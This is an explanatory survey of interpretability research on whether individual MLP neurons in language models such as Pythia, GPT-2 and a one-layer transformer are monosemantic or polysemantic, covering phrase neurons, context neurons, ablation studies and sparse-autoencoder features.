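These counts show only that suitable patterns exist, not that a layer's weights could produce them. Detecting "social security" requires a logical AND, since the previous token must be "social" and the current one "security". *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) proves that a single MLP layer can compute the AND of every pair among m features, up to a small error, with a number of neurons that grows only as about m^(2/3), even though the number of pairs grows as m². The scheme is therefore feasible in principle, but the proof uses weights designed for the purpose, and Pythia's weights come from training.

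### The pigeonhole argument

Gurnee and colleagues use the pigeonhole principle to connect superposition to polysemanticity. If a layer of n neurons responds to m features, and each feature activates at least one neuron, there are at least m feature-neuron pairs, so the average neuron responds to at least m/n features. If each feature activates three neurons, the average is 3m/n. When m is much larger than n, many neurons must be polysemantic.

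The argument is sound, but nobody has counted m. Gurnee and colleagues decoded 21 compound words from layers of 8,192 neurons, which is far too few to force features to share neurons. They argue that the total must be much higher because text contains enormously many rare features. For example, they think GPT-3 has probably learned about more people than it has neurons, which number about five million. That seems very likely, but it is an estimate of what a model has learned, not a measurement of the features in a layer.

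The neurons could also be polysemantic merely because the features are rotated relative to the neurons' axes. This isn't superposition under the strict definition in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, which also requires that one decoder recover the value of every feature in the set to a fixed accuracy.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the features were arbitrarily rotated relative to the neurons. In layers 1 to 4 of Pythia 1B, they compared the 50 neurons that best detected each compound word with the 50 best directions from a random mixture of the layer's neurons. The neurons did better, which wouldn't be expected if the features were arbitrarily rotated. Usually one to five neurons detected the word much better than the rest, and many others detected it weakly. The neurons therefore matter as individual units in these layers, but this doesn't establish how many phrases they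 represent.

### Evidence from the weights

A different line of evidence compares the weights of early and late layers. Gurnee and colleagues start from an idealised case, in which n mutually exclusive features have to fit into two dimensions. They place the features at equal distances around a circle of radius α, as in the pentagon from *Toy Models of Superposition*, and recover them with

x = ReLU(W Wᵀ x + b)

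where x has a 1 for the feature that is present and 0 everywhere else, and each row of W is one of the points on the circle. Before b is added, the feature that is present gets a score of α² and its nearest neighbours get α² cos(2π/n). The final outputs should be 1 and 0, which requires

α² (1 − cos(2π/n)) = 1 and b = −α² cos(2π/n)

With five features, α is 1.2 and b is −0.45. With ten, α is 2.3 and b is −4.2, and with a hundred, α is 22.5 and b is about −506. As the features get closer together, the weights must grow to separate neighbours, and the bias must become more negative to suppress all but one of them.

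Large input weights with large negative biases might therefore be a sign of superposition. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the length of each neuron's input weight vector by its bias, in every layer of all seven models, and found that the early layers had unusually large negative products. They conclude that roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers use much more superposition than the rest.

They call this suggestive and explain why it is indirect. The idealised case has one ReLU unit for every feature, so the crowding is in the two-dimensional space that the units read from, which corresponds to the residual stream, and not among the neurons. They expect crowding among neurons to produce similar weights, but they haven't derived this, and they acknowledge that something else could explain the pattern.

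Another possible explanation is that any neuron that stays silent on most text may need large weights and a large negative bias, whether it detects one rare thing or many. Later work on GPT-2 makes this more plausible. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared models that differed only in their random starting weights, and looked for neurons that fire on the same inputs in every model. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualified. Most had a clear interpretation, and their activations before the nonlinearity were usually negative and occasionally very high, as one would expect of monosemantic neurons. Yet they also tended to have larger weights and larger negative biases than other neurons in the same layer. This doesn't account for the difference between early and late layers, but it does mean that we can't determine from the weights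 alone whether a neuron is polysemantic.

### Superposition or composition

Suppose no single neuron detects a property well but three together do. Superposition would explain this, but so would composition, in which the property is built from simpler features that each have their own neuron.

Those simpler features could be mutually exclusive. A model might have no neuron for athletes in general but one for baseball players, one for basketball players and so on, so a probe for "athlete" would need several neurons. Checking whether the neurons are active together can reveal this case, because only one would be active for any given athlete, whereas in superposition several are active at once. The three "social security" neurons all respond to the same phrase, so they aren't mutually exclusive.

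Co-activation doesn't help when the simpler features are conditions that must all hold. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female soccer player. A model could represent this with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer. All three would be active on the right examples, but each would also fire on many others, and only their sum would identify the combination. The "social security" neurons behave this way.

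The contrast examples rule out the simplest form of composition. A neuron for the word "security" would respond to "national security" as strongly as to "social security", and a neuron for a preceding "social" would respond to "social media". The three neurons mostly did neither. They could still represent subtler conditions, such as "a government benefit" or "a fixed two-word phrase", and the best way to check is to look at what else each neuron responds to. Under composition, those other phrases should have something in common, which superposition doesn't require. Gurnee and colleagues found that early neurons fire on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. This favours superposition, at least if people are good judges of what is unrelated.

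Olah warns more generally that a probe can succeed for a feature that nothing in the layer represents by itself. In a layer with a separate neuron for each coloured shape (red circle, red square, blue circle and so on), a probe for "red" would succeed by adding up the neurons for all the red shapes. Similarly, a successful probe for "social security" shows that the information is available in the layer, but not that the model treats the phrase as a unit.

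### Later tests of phrase neurons

In late 2023, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind investigated how such neurons compute their answers by studying how Pythia 2.8B gets from an athlete's two-token name to the right sport. They used about 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players. Their simplest hypothesis, much like the "social security" scheme, was that each neuron would detect several names by itself. For example, a neuron might fire when the first name is Michael or Tim and the surname is Jordan or Duncan. This would wrongly include Tim Jordan, but other neurons would cover different sets of athletes, and the errors would cancel out when the neurons' outputs were added together.

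They tested whether a neuron really performs an AND by calculating its non-linear excess, here for Michael Jordan:

E(Michael Jordan) − E(other first name, Jordan) − E(Michael, other surname) + E(neither)

where E is the average activation. A neuron that simply adds up evidence from the two names might have averages of 2, 1, 1 and 0, which gives an excess of 0. If the first average is 5 instead, the excess is 3. The team measured how much of this excess arose in each neuron's own nonlinearity, and how much was already present in its input. Among the neurons in layers 2 to 6 that directly affected the predicted sport, their own nonlinearities accounted for only about 23% of the total in the median case. Most of the combining had happened earlier. Cutting the connections between these layers also hurt performance, and the neurons that mattered for one fact about Michael Jordan were mostly not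 those that mattered for another. The team rejected the simple hypothesis, though they were wary of leaning too heavily on such a complicated measurement.

This result probably doesn't carry over to N111. In Pythia, the attention and MLP blocks of a layer read the same input, so the MLP neurons in layer 0 receive only the current token. MLP neurons can first combine two tokens in layer 1, so no earlier MLP neuron could have combined them for N111. In later layers, a neuron that fires on a phrase may only be passing on what earlier neurons computed.

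In the sports study, neuron 6045 in layer 5 was more active on a baseball player than on another athlete about 89% of the time, and replacing its activation with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. On Wikipedia, however, it also fired on "External" in the heading "External Links" and on the "goal" of "goalkeeping". These activations, which the team didn't pursue, suggest that a neuron can be important for one subject and still be polysemantic.

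Some early neurons do appear to have a single narrow role. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT, a family of models from Meta. These models use ReLU, so a neuron is either zero or active. They looked for neurons that respond to one to five tokens, fire at least 95% of the time when those tokens appear, and have at least 95% of their activity on those tokens. The largest model, with 66 billion parameters, had 5,351 of these neurons. Most detect variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather". Larger models had more of them, and the same trend held for two- and three-token phrases.

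So not all early neurons are like N111, and a larger model may have room for more specialized neurons. But those 5,351 neurons are a small share of the more than two million in that model. The test also used a little over 5 million tokens, while N111's German words dominated its top examples only in a search of 10 billion.

Context might also reduce interference between phrases. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, found that late layers of Pythia 70M continue certain three-token German phrases only if an earlier neuron has detected German text. They speculate that this keeps unrelated text from partly activating the phrase detectors. This is less certain because, earlier in training, the model predicted the phrases almost as well before it depended on the German neuron. By the end of training, though, ablating that neuron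 more than doubled the loss on these phrases, which Quirke and colleagues had selected because the neuron mattered for predicting them.

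## Pythia and GPT-2 Small neurons for languages, code and grammar

The German neuron in Pythia 70M responds to German text in general rather than to particular phrases. Gurnee and colleagues call neurons that respond to a kind of text "context neurons" and found them mainly in the middle layers of the Pythia models. These neurons appear monosemantic, unlike the phrase neurons.

One reason to expect this is that the language of a passage affects the prediction of almost every token in it, so interference with the language feature would raise the loss on a lot of text. Another is that a model has to infer the language from many small clues, so it may represent "French" as a matter of degree. A graded feature like this is harder to store in superposition than a feature for a phrase.

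### French, Go and patents

Gurnee and colleagues probed for nine languages in proceedings of the European Parliament, nine programming languages in files from GitHub, and nine sources of text within the Pile, such as Wikipedia and the US patent office. The probes used each neuron's average activation over a passage. This average may not distinguish a neuron that responds to French in general from one that fires only on French nouns, so they also recorded the activation on every token. They found neurons that fire on nearly every kind of token in one context and rarely outside it. Their main examples respond to French, to code in the programming language Go, and to patents.

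The Go neuron is 1B.L6.N3108, in layer 6 of Pythia 1B. Many programming languages use the word "return", but this neuron fires on it only in Go code. Context neurons may therefore help later layers disambiguate tokens that mean different things in different contexts. "Die", for example, is a verb in English and an article in German.

To test whether the model uses these neurons, Gurnee and colleagues set a neuron's activation to zero on every token and measured the loss on passages from each context. The loss rose in the neuron's own context and barely changed in the others. Zeroing one neuron in Pythia 70M raised the loss on French passages by 8% on average, while zeroing one in Pythia 6.9B raised the loss by only 0.2%.

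A single neuron probably matters less in the larger model, which has about 524,000 neurons instead of 12,000. But the two figures may not describe the same kind of neuron. Gurnee and colleagues don't give the context for the 0.2%, and their further examples are language neurons in the 70M model but text-source neurons in the 6.9B model. Larger models may also divide a feature among several neurons, so that losing any one of them does less damage. Where a small model has one neuron for text in capitals, a large one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code, and shouting on the internet.

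Other models do not always have such selective neurons. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) describes a search for neurons specific to English and to each of 11 programming languages. Deactivating the neurons found for some languages hurt other languages just as much. In CodeLlama 7B, a code model from Meta, only the English neurons had a clearly larger effect on their own language than on others. The models and search method differ from those used in 2023, so these results don't cast doubt on the Go neuron, but that neuron may not be typical.

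### Why selective damage doesn't prove monosemanticity

The ablation results are good evidence that the French neuron helps the model predict French. They also make it unlikely that the neuron has a second role both common and important in the other contexts tested. They can't rule out a rare second role, because the loss is an average over many tokens.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the French neuron also fires on the names of certain chemicals, which make up one in 100,000 tokens of English text. If the average loss on English is 2, and ablating the neuron raises the loss on those names from 2 to 4, the English average rises to 2.00002. This 0.001% increase is too small to notice, even though ablation adds 2 to the loss on each name, compared with 0.16 on a typical French token if the loss there rises 8% from 2.

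Recording activations doesn't solve the problem either, because the parliamentary passages contain about 14 million tokens and would probably include no example of something that occurs once in 100 million. The passages also resemble one another in style and subject, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a probe could pick up a style or topic instead of a language. They suggest reading a neuron's top-activating examples in kinds of text unlikely to contain much French.

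A neuron could plausibly have rare extra roles, because features that never occur together can share a neuron with little harm to the model. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a layer of 100 neurons, each of which represents one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. The two kinds of text rarely mix, so the rest of the model could use other information about the context to distinguish the two features. Ablating such a neuron would visibly damage performance on both kinds of text, but if the second kind were very rare, the neuron would look like a pure Python neuron. For this reason, Gurnee and colleagues call their context neurons only "seemingly" monosemantic, and in 2023 they knew of no rigorous demonstration of monosemanticity in a transformer language model.

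Such a demonstration would also require an exact definition of the feature. Many of the code neurons don't fire in code comments, which are ordinary prose. The French neuron fires in English text on French names and other words with strong ties to France. These activations are errors if the feature is "text in French", but not if it is something like "connected with France".

Language and culture are at least partly separable in some models. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) zeroed groups of neurons and measured the change in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. Neurons specific to a culture but not to a language accounted for about 76% of the increase in perplexity from zeroing all the culture neurons. These were large groups of neurons in bigger models, and a model as small as Pythia 70M may have too few neurons to separate language from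 culture.

### When ablation does little damage

Ablation can also fail to reveal a neuron's role. Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons in Pythia that indicate a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person is alive. Ablating them one at a time had very little effect on how well the model classified people by these properties. The model may have computed the property in an earlier layer, in which case the neuron only responds to the result, or other neurons may carry the same information.

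*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of such redundancy. It identifies six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, each in a different layer, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". On prompts ending in "an", removing all six gave a median KL divergence of 4.99 between the model's predictions before and after, where zero means no change. Removing six random neurons usually gave a value near zero.

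They then tried every subset of the six on 100 prompts, with nearly all the other MLP neurons in those six layers switched off. The mean divergence was 4.56 with none of the six active and 0.06 with all of them. Removing any single neuron left it between 0.06 and 0.07, so ablating them one at a time would have made all six look unimportant. Yet one of them, in layer 14, restored most of the original prediction when it was the only one of the six active.

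Some groups of neurons are more redundant than others. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. The language neurons in Llama 3.1 8B seem more redundant. The model has many language-specific neurons, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports none that controls the output language by itself.

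### The German neuron in more detail

Quirke and colleagues tested how well each neuron in Pythia 70M separates German from English. They recorded 10,000 activations on each language, fitted a one-neuron probe to most of these activations and tested it on the rest. Neuron 669 in layer 3 did best, with an F1 of 0.97.

The ablation replaced the neuron's activation with its average on English text rather than with zero, and it raised the loss on German by more than 10%.

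They also split the neuron's effect into direct and indirect parts. To measure the direct effect, they ran the intact model and stored the outputs of all later layers, then ran it again with the neuron ablated and those layers' outputs replaced by the stored ones. Any change in the predictions must then come from the neuron's own output weights acting through the unembedding. To measure the indirect effect, they left the neuron intact and replaced the later layers' outputs with those produced when it is ablated.

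Both effects are large. The neuron directly raises the scores of common German tokens and hardly changes those of common English ones. It also indirectly enables the later neurons that continue German phrases. Both effects have the same trigger and help with German, so they don't make the neuron polysemantic.

However, an accurate neuron is not necessarily important to the model. At some point in training, 229 neurons distinguished German from English with an F1 of at least 0.85, but most of them soon lost this ability. Quirke and colleagues ablated the 229 neurons one at a time, and for most of them this had no noticeable effect on the loss in either language. Because the neurons were ablated individually, redundancy like that of the "an" neurons could have hidden a shared role.

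Even neuron 669 may have roles besides detecting German, since Quirke and colleagues say it may contribute to other circuits they didn't find. They also compared German only with English, so the probe's F1 score doesn't show how the neuron responds to Dutch, which shares many short words with German.

### Verbs, sports and titles

Some neurons respond to a narrower or broader property than the one a researcher was looking for. Gurnee and colleagues describe two neurons in Pythia 6.9B that divide verbs in an unusual way.

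Probing for passive verbs identified L8.N8915, which has high recall but low precision. It fires on all passive verbs, but also on prepositions next to them and on past participles in clauses that modify a noun. It should fire on "written", and perhaps on "by", in "the letter was written by a clerk". It should also fire on "written" in "the letter written by a clerk", which many grammars wouldn't call a passive verb. The neuron appears to respond to passive constructions in a broad sense, which is a reasonable category even if the probing dataset's labels didn't include it.

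L9.N7566 has the opposite profile, with low recall and high precision for verbs in general. It fires on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passives, verbs used as adjectives, or past participles in certain grammatical roles. It also doesn't fire on main verbs with plural subjects, which have no obvious connection to the other exceptions. Apart from this last exception, it looks like the complement of L8.N8915.

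Gurnee and colleagues don't report ablating either neuron, but there is evidence that such neurons matter as a group. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports that disabling the 5,228 neurons most closely tied to grammatical categories, out of a model's 458,752 MLP neurons, changed the category of the predicted next word 41.2% of the time. Disabling the same number of random neurons in each layer changed it 3.6% of the time. This shows that the group has a causal role, but not exactly what any one neuron responds to.

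Several other neurons in the Pythia study appeared to detect the names of athletes in a given sport. But when Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation for each token in the vocabulary, they found that the neurons respond to words about the sport in general, including athletes' names. The exception was the hockey neuron, which seemed to respond to Canada. The probing data consisted of athletes' names, and so many hockey players are Canadian that a neuron for Canadian things could look like a hockey neuron.

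A neuron for the titles of scientific papers looked even more convincing, with an F1 above 0.95, but paper titles account for less than half of its activations. As with the compound-word neurons, ordinary text contains so many other tokens that a neuron firing on even a tiny share of them can fire more often on those than on its target. Gurnee and colleagues read the remaining activations and found that they were on section titles.

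A neuron's logit weights can help show what it does. Some Pythia neurons always fire on punctuation that ends a sentence. They raise the scores of most capitalised tokens, particularly words like "Finally" and "However", and lower those of most lowercase tokens. They also lower the scores of names and chemical symbols, which are capitalised wherever they appear. This pattern fits a role in starting new sentences very well. But the lowercase tokens whose scores they raise most include "amazon" and "wordpress", so Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the neurons also help to build web addresses, where such names often follow a full stop.

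### One unfamiliar role or several?

An observer with the wrong category in mind could classify any of these neurons as polysemantic. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* illustrates this with an analogy from physics. A gauge that measures entropy rises when a system gets warmer, but also when two separate gases mix. Someone who had never heard of entropy might conclude that the gauge measures two unrelated things.

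The title neuron is an easy case because "titles" covers both kinds of activation. In harder cases, a neuron is more likely to have one role if a description of its activations also predicts where it stays silent, and if its output, which always has the same direction, is useful for all of its inputs. By these standards, L8.N8915 probably has a single role, but N111, the Pythia neuron that fires on "prime factors" and on German words for beauty, almost certainly doesn't. The end-of-sentence neurons fall somewhere between, since they have one kind of trigger but their output serves two purposes.

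Some neurons that seem to combine two concepts may instead respond to a single word with two senses. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, investigated this with 407 ambiguous English words in nine models, from GPT-2 to a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. They compared MLP activations for pairs of sentences and found that, in all nine models, the same word in two senses, such as a financial "bank" and a river "bank", produced more similar activations than two different words with the same meaning.

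They then looked at individual neurons in GPT-2. For each neuron and each word, they measured the gap between its average activations on the two senses, relative to the spread of the activations:

selectivity = |mean on sense A − mean on sense B| / standard deviation

They also made a separate selection, ignoring word senses, of the neurons that fire most reliably on one particular word. Of these neurons, 67.3% had a selectivity below 0.5, meaning they barely distinguished the senses, and only 0.1% had a selectivity above 2. A neuron that fires on both kinds of bank may therefore just respond to the word "bank". The "press" neuron in the 2020 study by Geva's group appears to be this kind of neuron.

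Ait Hou and Hwa also ablated groups of 142 GPT-2 neurons by setting each neuron to its average value. The results cover 53 words.

| Neurons ablated | Change in perplexity, sense A | Change in perplexity, sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Not selective | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The neurons selective for sense B clearly matter for sense B and hardly at all for sense A. The result for sense A is weaker, because ablating random neurons changed the perplexity by about the same amount, though in the opposite direction.

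Shared words explain only some of the apparent polysemanticity. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score for shared words, about 10% of the neurons it had flagged in GPT-2 no longer counted as polysemantic. They consider 10% a lower bound. But no such correction could apply to N111, whose phrases have no word in common.

### Context neurons from the weights of GPT-2 Small

All of these studies started from activations on text, so poorly chosen text could have distorted the results. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found context neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small by analyzing almost only the model's weights. In GPT-2, the MLP block comes after the attention block, so even first-layer neurons can respond to earlier tokens, unlike those in Pythia.

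An attention block consists of several heads, each of which takes a weighted average over the tokens so far. For a fixed current token, Gibson shows that the weight a first-layer head gives to the token x_i at position i is approximately

weight_i = p_i c(x_i) / Σ_j p_j c(x_j)

where p_i depends only on the position and c(x_i) mainly on which token it is. The denominator is inconvenient because it depends on the entire text. But six of the twelve heads spread their attention over many tokens and don't strongly prefer some tokens to others. For these heads, the denominator is a sum of many small terms and comes out roughly the same for most texts. Gibson measured it on a single "calibration text" and then treated it as a constant. The six heads together then add approximately the following to the input of neuron j:

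Σ_i p_i s_j(x_i)

Here p_i is a typical position weight for the six heads, and s_j(x_i) is a token score, which Gibson calculated from the weights for every token in the vocabulary. The neuron in effect adds up evidence from the surrounding words. Gibson selected the neurons whose 20th-highest token score exceeded 5 and found that most correspond to a topic, such as astronomy, religion or computer code.

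Neuron 704 separates Commonwealth from American English. Its highest-scoring tokens include "favour", "colour", "whilst", "London" and "Labour", and its lowest include "favor", "color", "gotten", "Texas" and "baseball". "Recogn" also scores high, probably because GPT-2 has a single token for "recognize" but splits "recognise". "Isis" is another high scorer, which makes sense because some British newspapers write the jihadist group's name that way, while American ones use "ISIS".

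The neuron wasn't active on the calibration text, so its description can't be a product of that text, which is an advantage over using top-activating examples. The description still takes some judgement, though. Gibson used the language model DeepSeek R1 to label the neurons, and its label for this same list was "UK Culture and Governance". The list supports both readings, since it contains British spellings as well as British places and institutions. Because the scores are added together, an article about London in American spelling would contribute scores in both directions. The French neuron in Pythia fires on French names in English text, which would be expected if it worked in a similar way, but nobody has shown that it does.

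On 1,000 random texts, the approximation had a median correlation of 0.95 with the true contribution of the six heads. It is less accurate for texts such as the Bible, which have an unusual share of very common words. It also omits the contributions of the current token and the other six heads to a neuron's activation. Gibson calculated the scores with "the" as the current token, so a neuron with a list of related context words could still fire on unrelated tokens for other reasons. Gibson reports no ablations.

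The published lists also don't show what share of first-layer neurons have a single role, because Gibson left out neurons with offensive associations and told DeepSeek R1 to drop those with many meaningless fragments among their top tokens, but to tolerate a few tokens that didn't fit. Some of the remaining lists are still mixed. Neuron 254 has high scores for "suspect", "armed" and "knife", but also for "football", "concert" and "singer", and DeepSeek R1 labelled it "Crime and Public Events". The neuron could have two roles, but its list also includes "reportedly", "according" and "Saturday", so it may respond to local news. Measuring its activations on a crime novel and a concert review, neither written as news, would help decide between these explanations.

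## A one-layer transformer: neurons compared with dictionary features

Bricken and colleagues started with features rather than neurons. They used sparse autoencoders to find features with one clear meaning, then checked whether any neuron had the same meaning. They found no such neuron for the features they examined most closely.

### The model and its dictionaries

The model has a 128-dimensional residual stream and one attention block followed by one MLP block with 512 ReLU neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a very large amount for such a small model, because they suspected that long training would produce cleaner representations. They also trained a second model with the same design and data but different random starting weights.

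Only a normalisation step and the unembedding follow the MLP block, so a neuron changes each token's score by roughly the neuron's activation times its logit weight for that token.

To build the dictionaries, the researchers sampled 250 tokens from each of 40 million passages, recorded the 512 activations on each token, and trained autoencoders on 8 billion of these records. The autoencoders had from 512 to 131,072 features. Most of the paper is about one with 4,096 features, or eight per neuron. Of those features, 168 never fired on 100 million examples, and another 292 fired less than once in a million. The statistics on typical features exclude both groups.

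The neuron that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text is one of the 512 in this model. Bricken and colleagues list these four kinds of text but don't say how the neuron's activity divides among them or which dictionary features account for it. They give more detail on neuron 489, which they compare with a feature for Arabic script.

### A feature for Arabic script

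Feature 3450 fires on Arabic, Farsi, Urdu and possibly other languages written in Arabic script. It is easy to test because Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, keeps Arabic characters in blocks of their own. A program can therefore label the text without a human reader. Bricken and colleagues gave each string s a score:

score(s) = ln [P(s | Arabic) / P(s)] = ln [P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic)]

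The two forms are equal by Bayes' rule. The test sets P(Arabic | s) to 1 if all the characters in s are Arabic, and to 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. If P(Arabic) is 0.0013, the fraction of training tokens in Arabic script, a purely Arabic string scores about 6.6 and a string with any other character scores about −16.4. The test treats a full stop in an Arabic sentence as non-Arabic, so it can count some reasonable activations as errors.

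By this test, 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active are in Arabic script, which is over 600 times the share of Arabic script in the data. The figure rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. A feature's effect on the output grows with its activation, so errors at weak activations matter less than you would expect from their number.

Feature 3450 misses some Arabic text. In the random examples, it failed to fire on five cases of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", but another feature fired on all five. When the tokenizer splits an Arabic character into two tokens, feature 3450 typically fires only on the second, and a different feature fires on the first. Over 40 million tokens, the feature's activation had a correlation of 0.74 with the Arabic score.

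All this concerns what activates the feature. Bricken and colleagues also ran three tests of whether the feature affects the output sensibly. These tests are a useful check because the autoencoder had no information about the output when it learned the feature.

They first calculated the feature's logit weights. A feature is a combination of neurons, so apart from the normalisation step, its logit weight for a token t is the same combination of the neurons' logit weights:

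ℓ_feature(t) = Σ_i d_i ℓ_i(t)

Here d_i is neuron i's coefficient in the feature's direction. Most tokens have weights near zero. A small, separate group of Arabic characters and fragments of such characters has much higher weights.

To ablate the feature, they subtracted its contribution from all 512 activations on every token and ran the rest of the model. This made the Arabic tokens in a passage harder to predict, and the effect was larger where the feature had been more active. It also made some punctuation easier to predict, presumably because the feature raises the probability of Arabic characters relative to symbols that many scripts share.

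The last test "pinned" the feature, holding it at its highest observed value while the model generated text. The prompt was the numbers from 1 to 10, a sequence the model would normally continue. With the feature pinned, the model instead produced text that matched the feature's meaning.

### Looking for an Arabic neuron

A cleanly interpretable feature could simply be a neuron that was already monosemantic. Bricken and colleagues checked for such a neuron in several ways. In one, they searched the top 20 examples of every neuron for Arabic script and found only one neuron with a single such example. Of that neuron's other examples, 18 were in English and one was in Cyrillic.

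They also examined the feature's coefficients and found that 27 of the 512 neurons have coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude. The feature's direction has length 1, so if the feature were a single neuron, that neuron's coefficient would be close to 1 or −1 and the rest close to 0. If the feature were spread evenly over all 512 neurons, each coefficient would have a magnitude of 1/√512, or about 0.04.

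The three largest coefficients are negative, so the autoencoder reconstructs Arabic text partly by lowering the activations of three neurons. A ReLU neuron can't go below zero, so these neurons are presumably active on much other text and less active on Arabic. Top-activating examples don't reveal this role because they show only the text on which a neuron is most active.

Coefficients can mislead when some neurons have a larger range of activations than others, so Bricken and colleagues relied more on correlation. Neuron 489 correlates best with the feature. It responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic accounts for only a small fraction of the examples that activate it. Many of the tokens with its highest logit weights are Russian or Korean. Its logit weights for Arabic tokens are only very slightly positive overall, and some are negative.

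They found much the same for Hebrew script and for DNA sequences, which appear in text as long strings of the letters A, C, G and T.

| Feature | Correlation with the automatic test | Most correlated neuron | Correlation with the closest feature in the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 489 | 0.91 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 489 | 0.92 |
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | 67 | 0.92 |

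The Hebrew feature also responds weakly to other scripts. Its correlation with neuron 489 is only 0.1, and no neuron has the main block of Hebrew characters among its top examples. The table understates the DNA feature's accuracy. In all but two of the sampled cases where the feature and the test gave different results, the text was DNA that the test had missed, for instance because of the space in "TGG AGT". DNA makes up a tiny part of the examples for neuron 67 and doesn't appear among the top examples for neuron 227, which has the largest coefficient in the feature's direction.

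Bricken and colleagues chose these features because they are easy to test, so the three cases show that such features exist but not how common they are.

### What a cleaner feature implies about a neuron

It is tempting to infer that neuron 489 must be polysemantic because the same layer contains a much cleaner feature for Arabic. This doesn't follow. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of a corpus is not in English, and that a neuron fires with equal strength on all of that text and on nothing else. This neuron is monosemantic, although its one feature is broad. Suppose also that a dictionary feature fires with equal strength on all Arabic script, which is 0.13% of the corpus, and on nothing else. The correlation between the two is

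r = √[0.0013 × (1 − 0.05) / (0.05 × (1 − 0.0013))] ≈ 0.16

A monosemantic neuron and a perfect feature can have a very low correlation if one is broader than the other. The comparison with feature 3450 shows that neuron 489 is not an Arabic neuron. To find out whether it is polysemantic, we have to look at the neuron itself.

Bricken and colleagues think that neuron 489 represents several languages in superposition, which makes sense because a passage is rarely in two languages at once. But the neuron could also represent a single feature, "not in English". The logit weights help to decide between the two. Suppose a neuron fired on all non-English text and nothing else, and that this text made up 5% of the corpus. When it fired, every non-English token would be 20 times as likely as in the corpus overall. The increase would be the same for rare and common languages, so such a neuron should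 favour Arabic tokens about as much as Russian ones. Neuron 489 barely favours Arabic tokens, so it seems to represent a set of particular languages rather than non-English text in general.

The weights also provide some causal evidence. Neuron 489 is active on several languages and favours both Russian and Korean tokens, so it probably helps to predict both, which comes close to the stricter definition of polysemanticity from Barez and colleagues. This isn't certain because a neuron can favour a token that the rest of the model has already made very unlikely. Neuron 489 is still a less striking case than the citation neuron, whose inputs aren't even all foreign.

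The number of dictionary features that involve a neuron is also a poor guide to how many meanings it has. Anders (2024), in *How polysemantic can one neuron be?*, studied a two-layer model with 33 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories. The autoencoder for the second MLP layer had 32,768 features. For each feature, Anders found the neuron with the largest squared coefficient. Many neurons had the largest coefficient for only a handful of features, but neuron 703 had the largest for 475.

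This doesn't mean the neuron has 475 meanings. A neuron counts as first even if its coefficient is only slightly larger than the next neuron's, and squaring hides whether a feature raises or lowers the neuron's activation. A neuron with an unusually large range of activations would also tend to come first more often. Many of the features overlap, too. Several respond to "Once upon a time", and many others respond to excited text that is about to end in an exclamation mark.

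Anders labelled about 100 of the 475 features that had the strongest activations, as well as the 50 most closely aligned with neuron 703. The first group was fairly easy to label, but neuron 703 contributed little to those features' directions. The second group, in which 703 is most prominent, was harder to interpret, so the count of 475 does little to explain what makes the neuron fire.

It is probably normal for features to be spread over many neurons. Bricken and colleagues published a comment by Neel Nanda, who had repeated the main experiment on another one-layer model. About 4% of the features were each well explained by a single neuron, another 4% by two to ten neurons, and the remaining 92% were spread more widely. Nanda still found statistical signs that the neurons' axes differ from arbitrary directions.

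### Rating features and neurons across their whole range

To compare typical features with typical neurons, Bricken and colleagues had one annotator rate both without knowing which was which. To avoid relying on top-activating examples, they divided the range from zero to each neuron's or feature's highest activation into 11 equal bands and drew examples evenly from the bands.

Consider a neuron like the citation neuron, with invented numbers.

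| Kind of text | Active tokens | Activation on each | Share of active tokens | Share of total activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 100 | 10 | 1% | 10% |
| Citations | 900 | 5 | 9% | 45% |
| English dialogue | 9,000 | 0.5 | 90% | 45% |

The top 20 examples would all be Korean, and a reader would conclude that the neuron detects Korean. In a one-layer model, that label would not account for 90% of what the neuron adds to the logits. A random sample of 20 active tokens wouldn't be much better, because about 18 would be dialogue and there is an 82% chance that none would be Korean. Sampling evenly across the bands includes all three kinds of text.

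The annotator, Adam Jermyn, formed one interpretation for each neuron or feature and scored it out of 14. The score covered his confidence in the interpretation (up to 3 points), how well the strongly activating tokens fitted it (5), how well the logit weights fitted it (3), and how specific it was (3). Poorly fitting logit weights could earn a point if the tokens that didn't fit had clearly smaller weights. Jermyn scored 412 bands from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 0 for neurons, meaning he couldn't form any hypothesis about the typical neuron, and 12 for features. The team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

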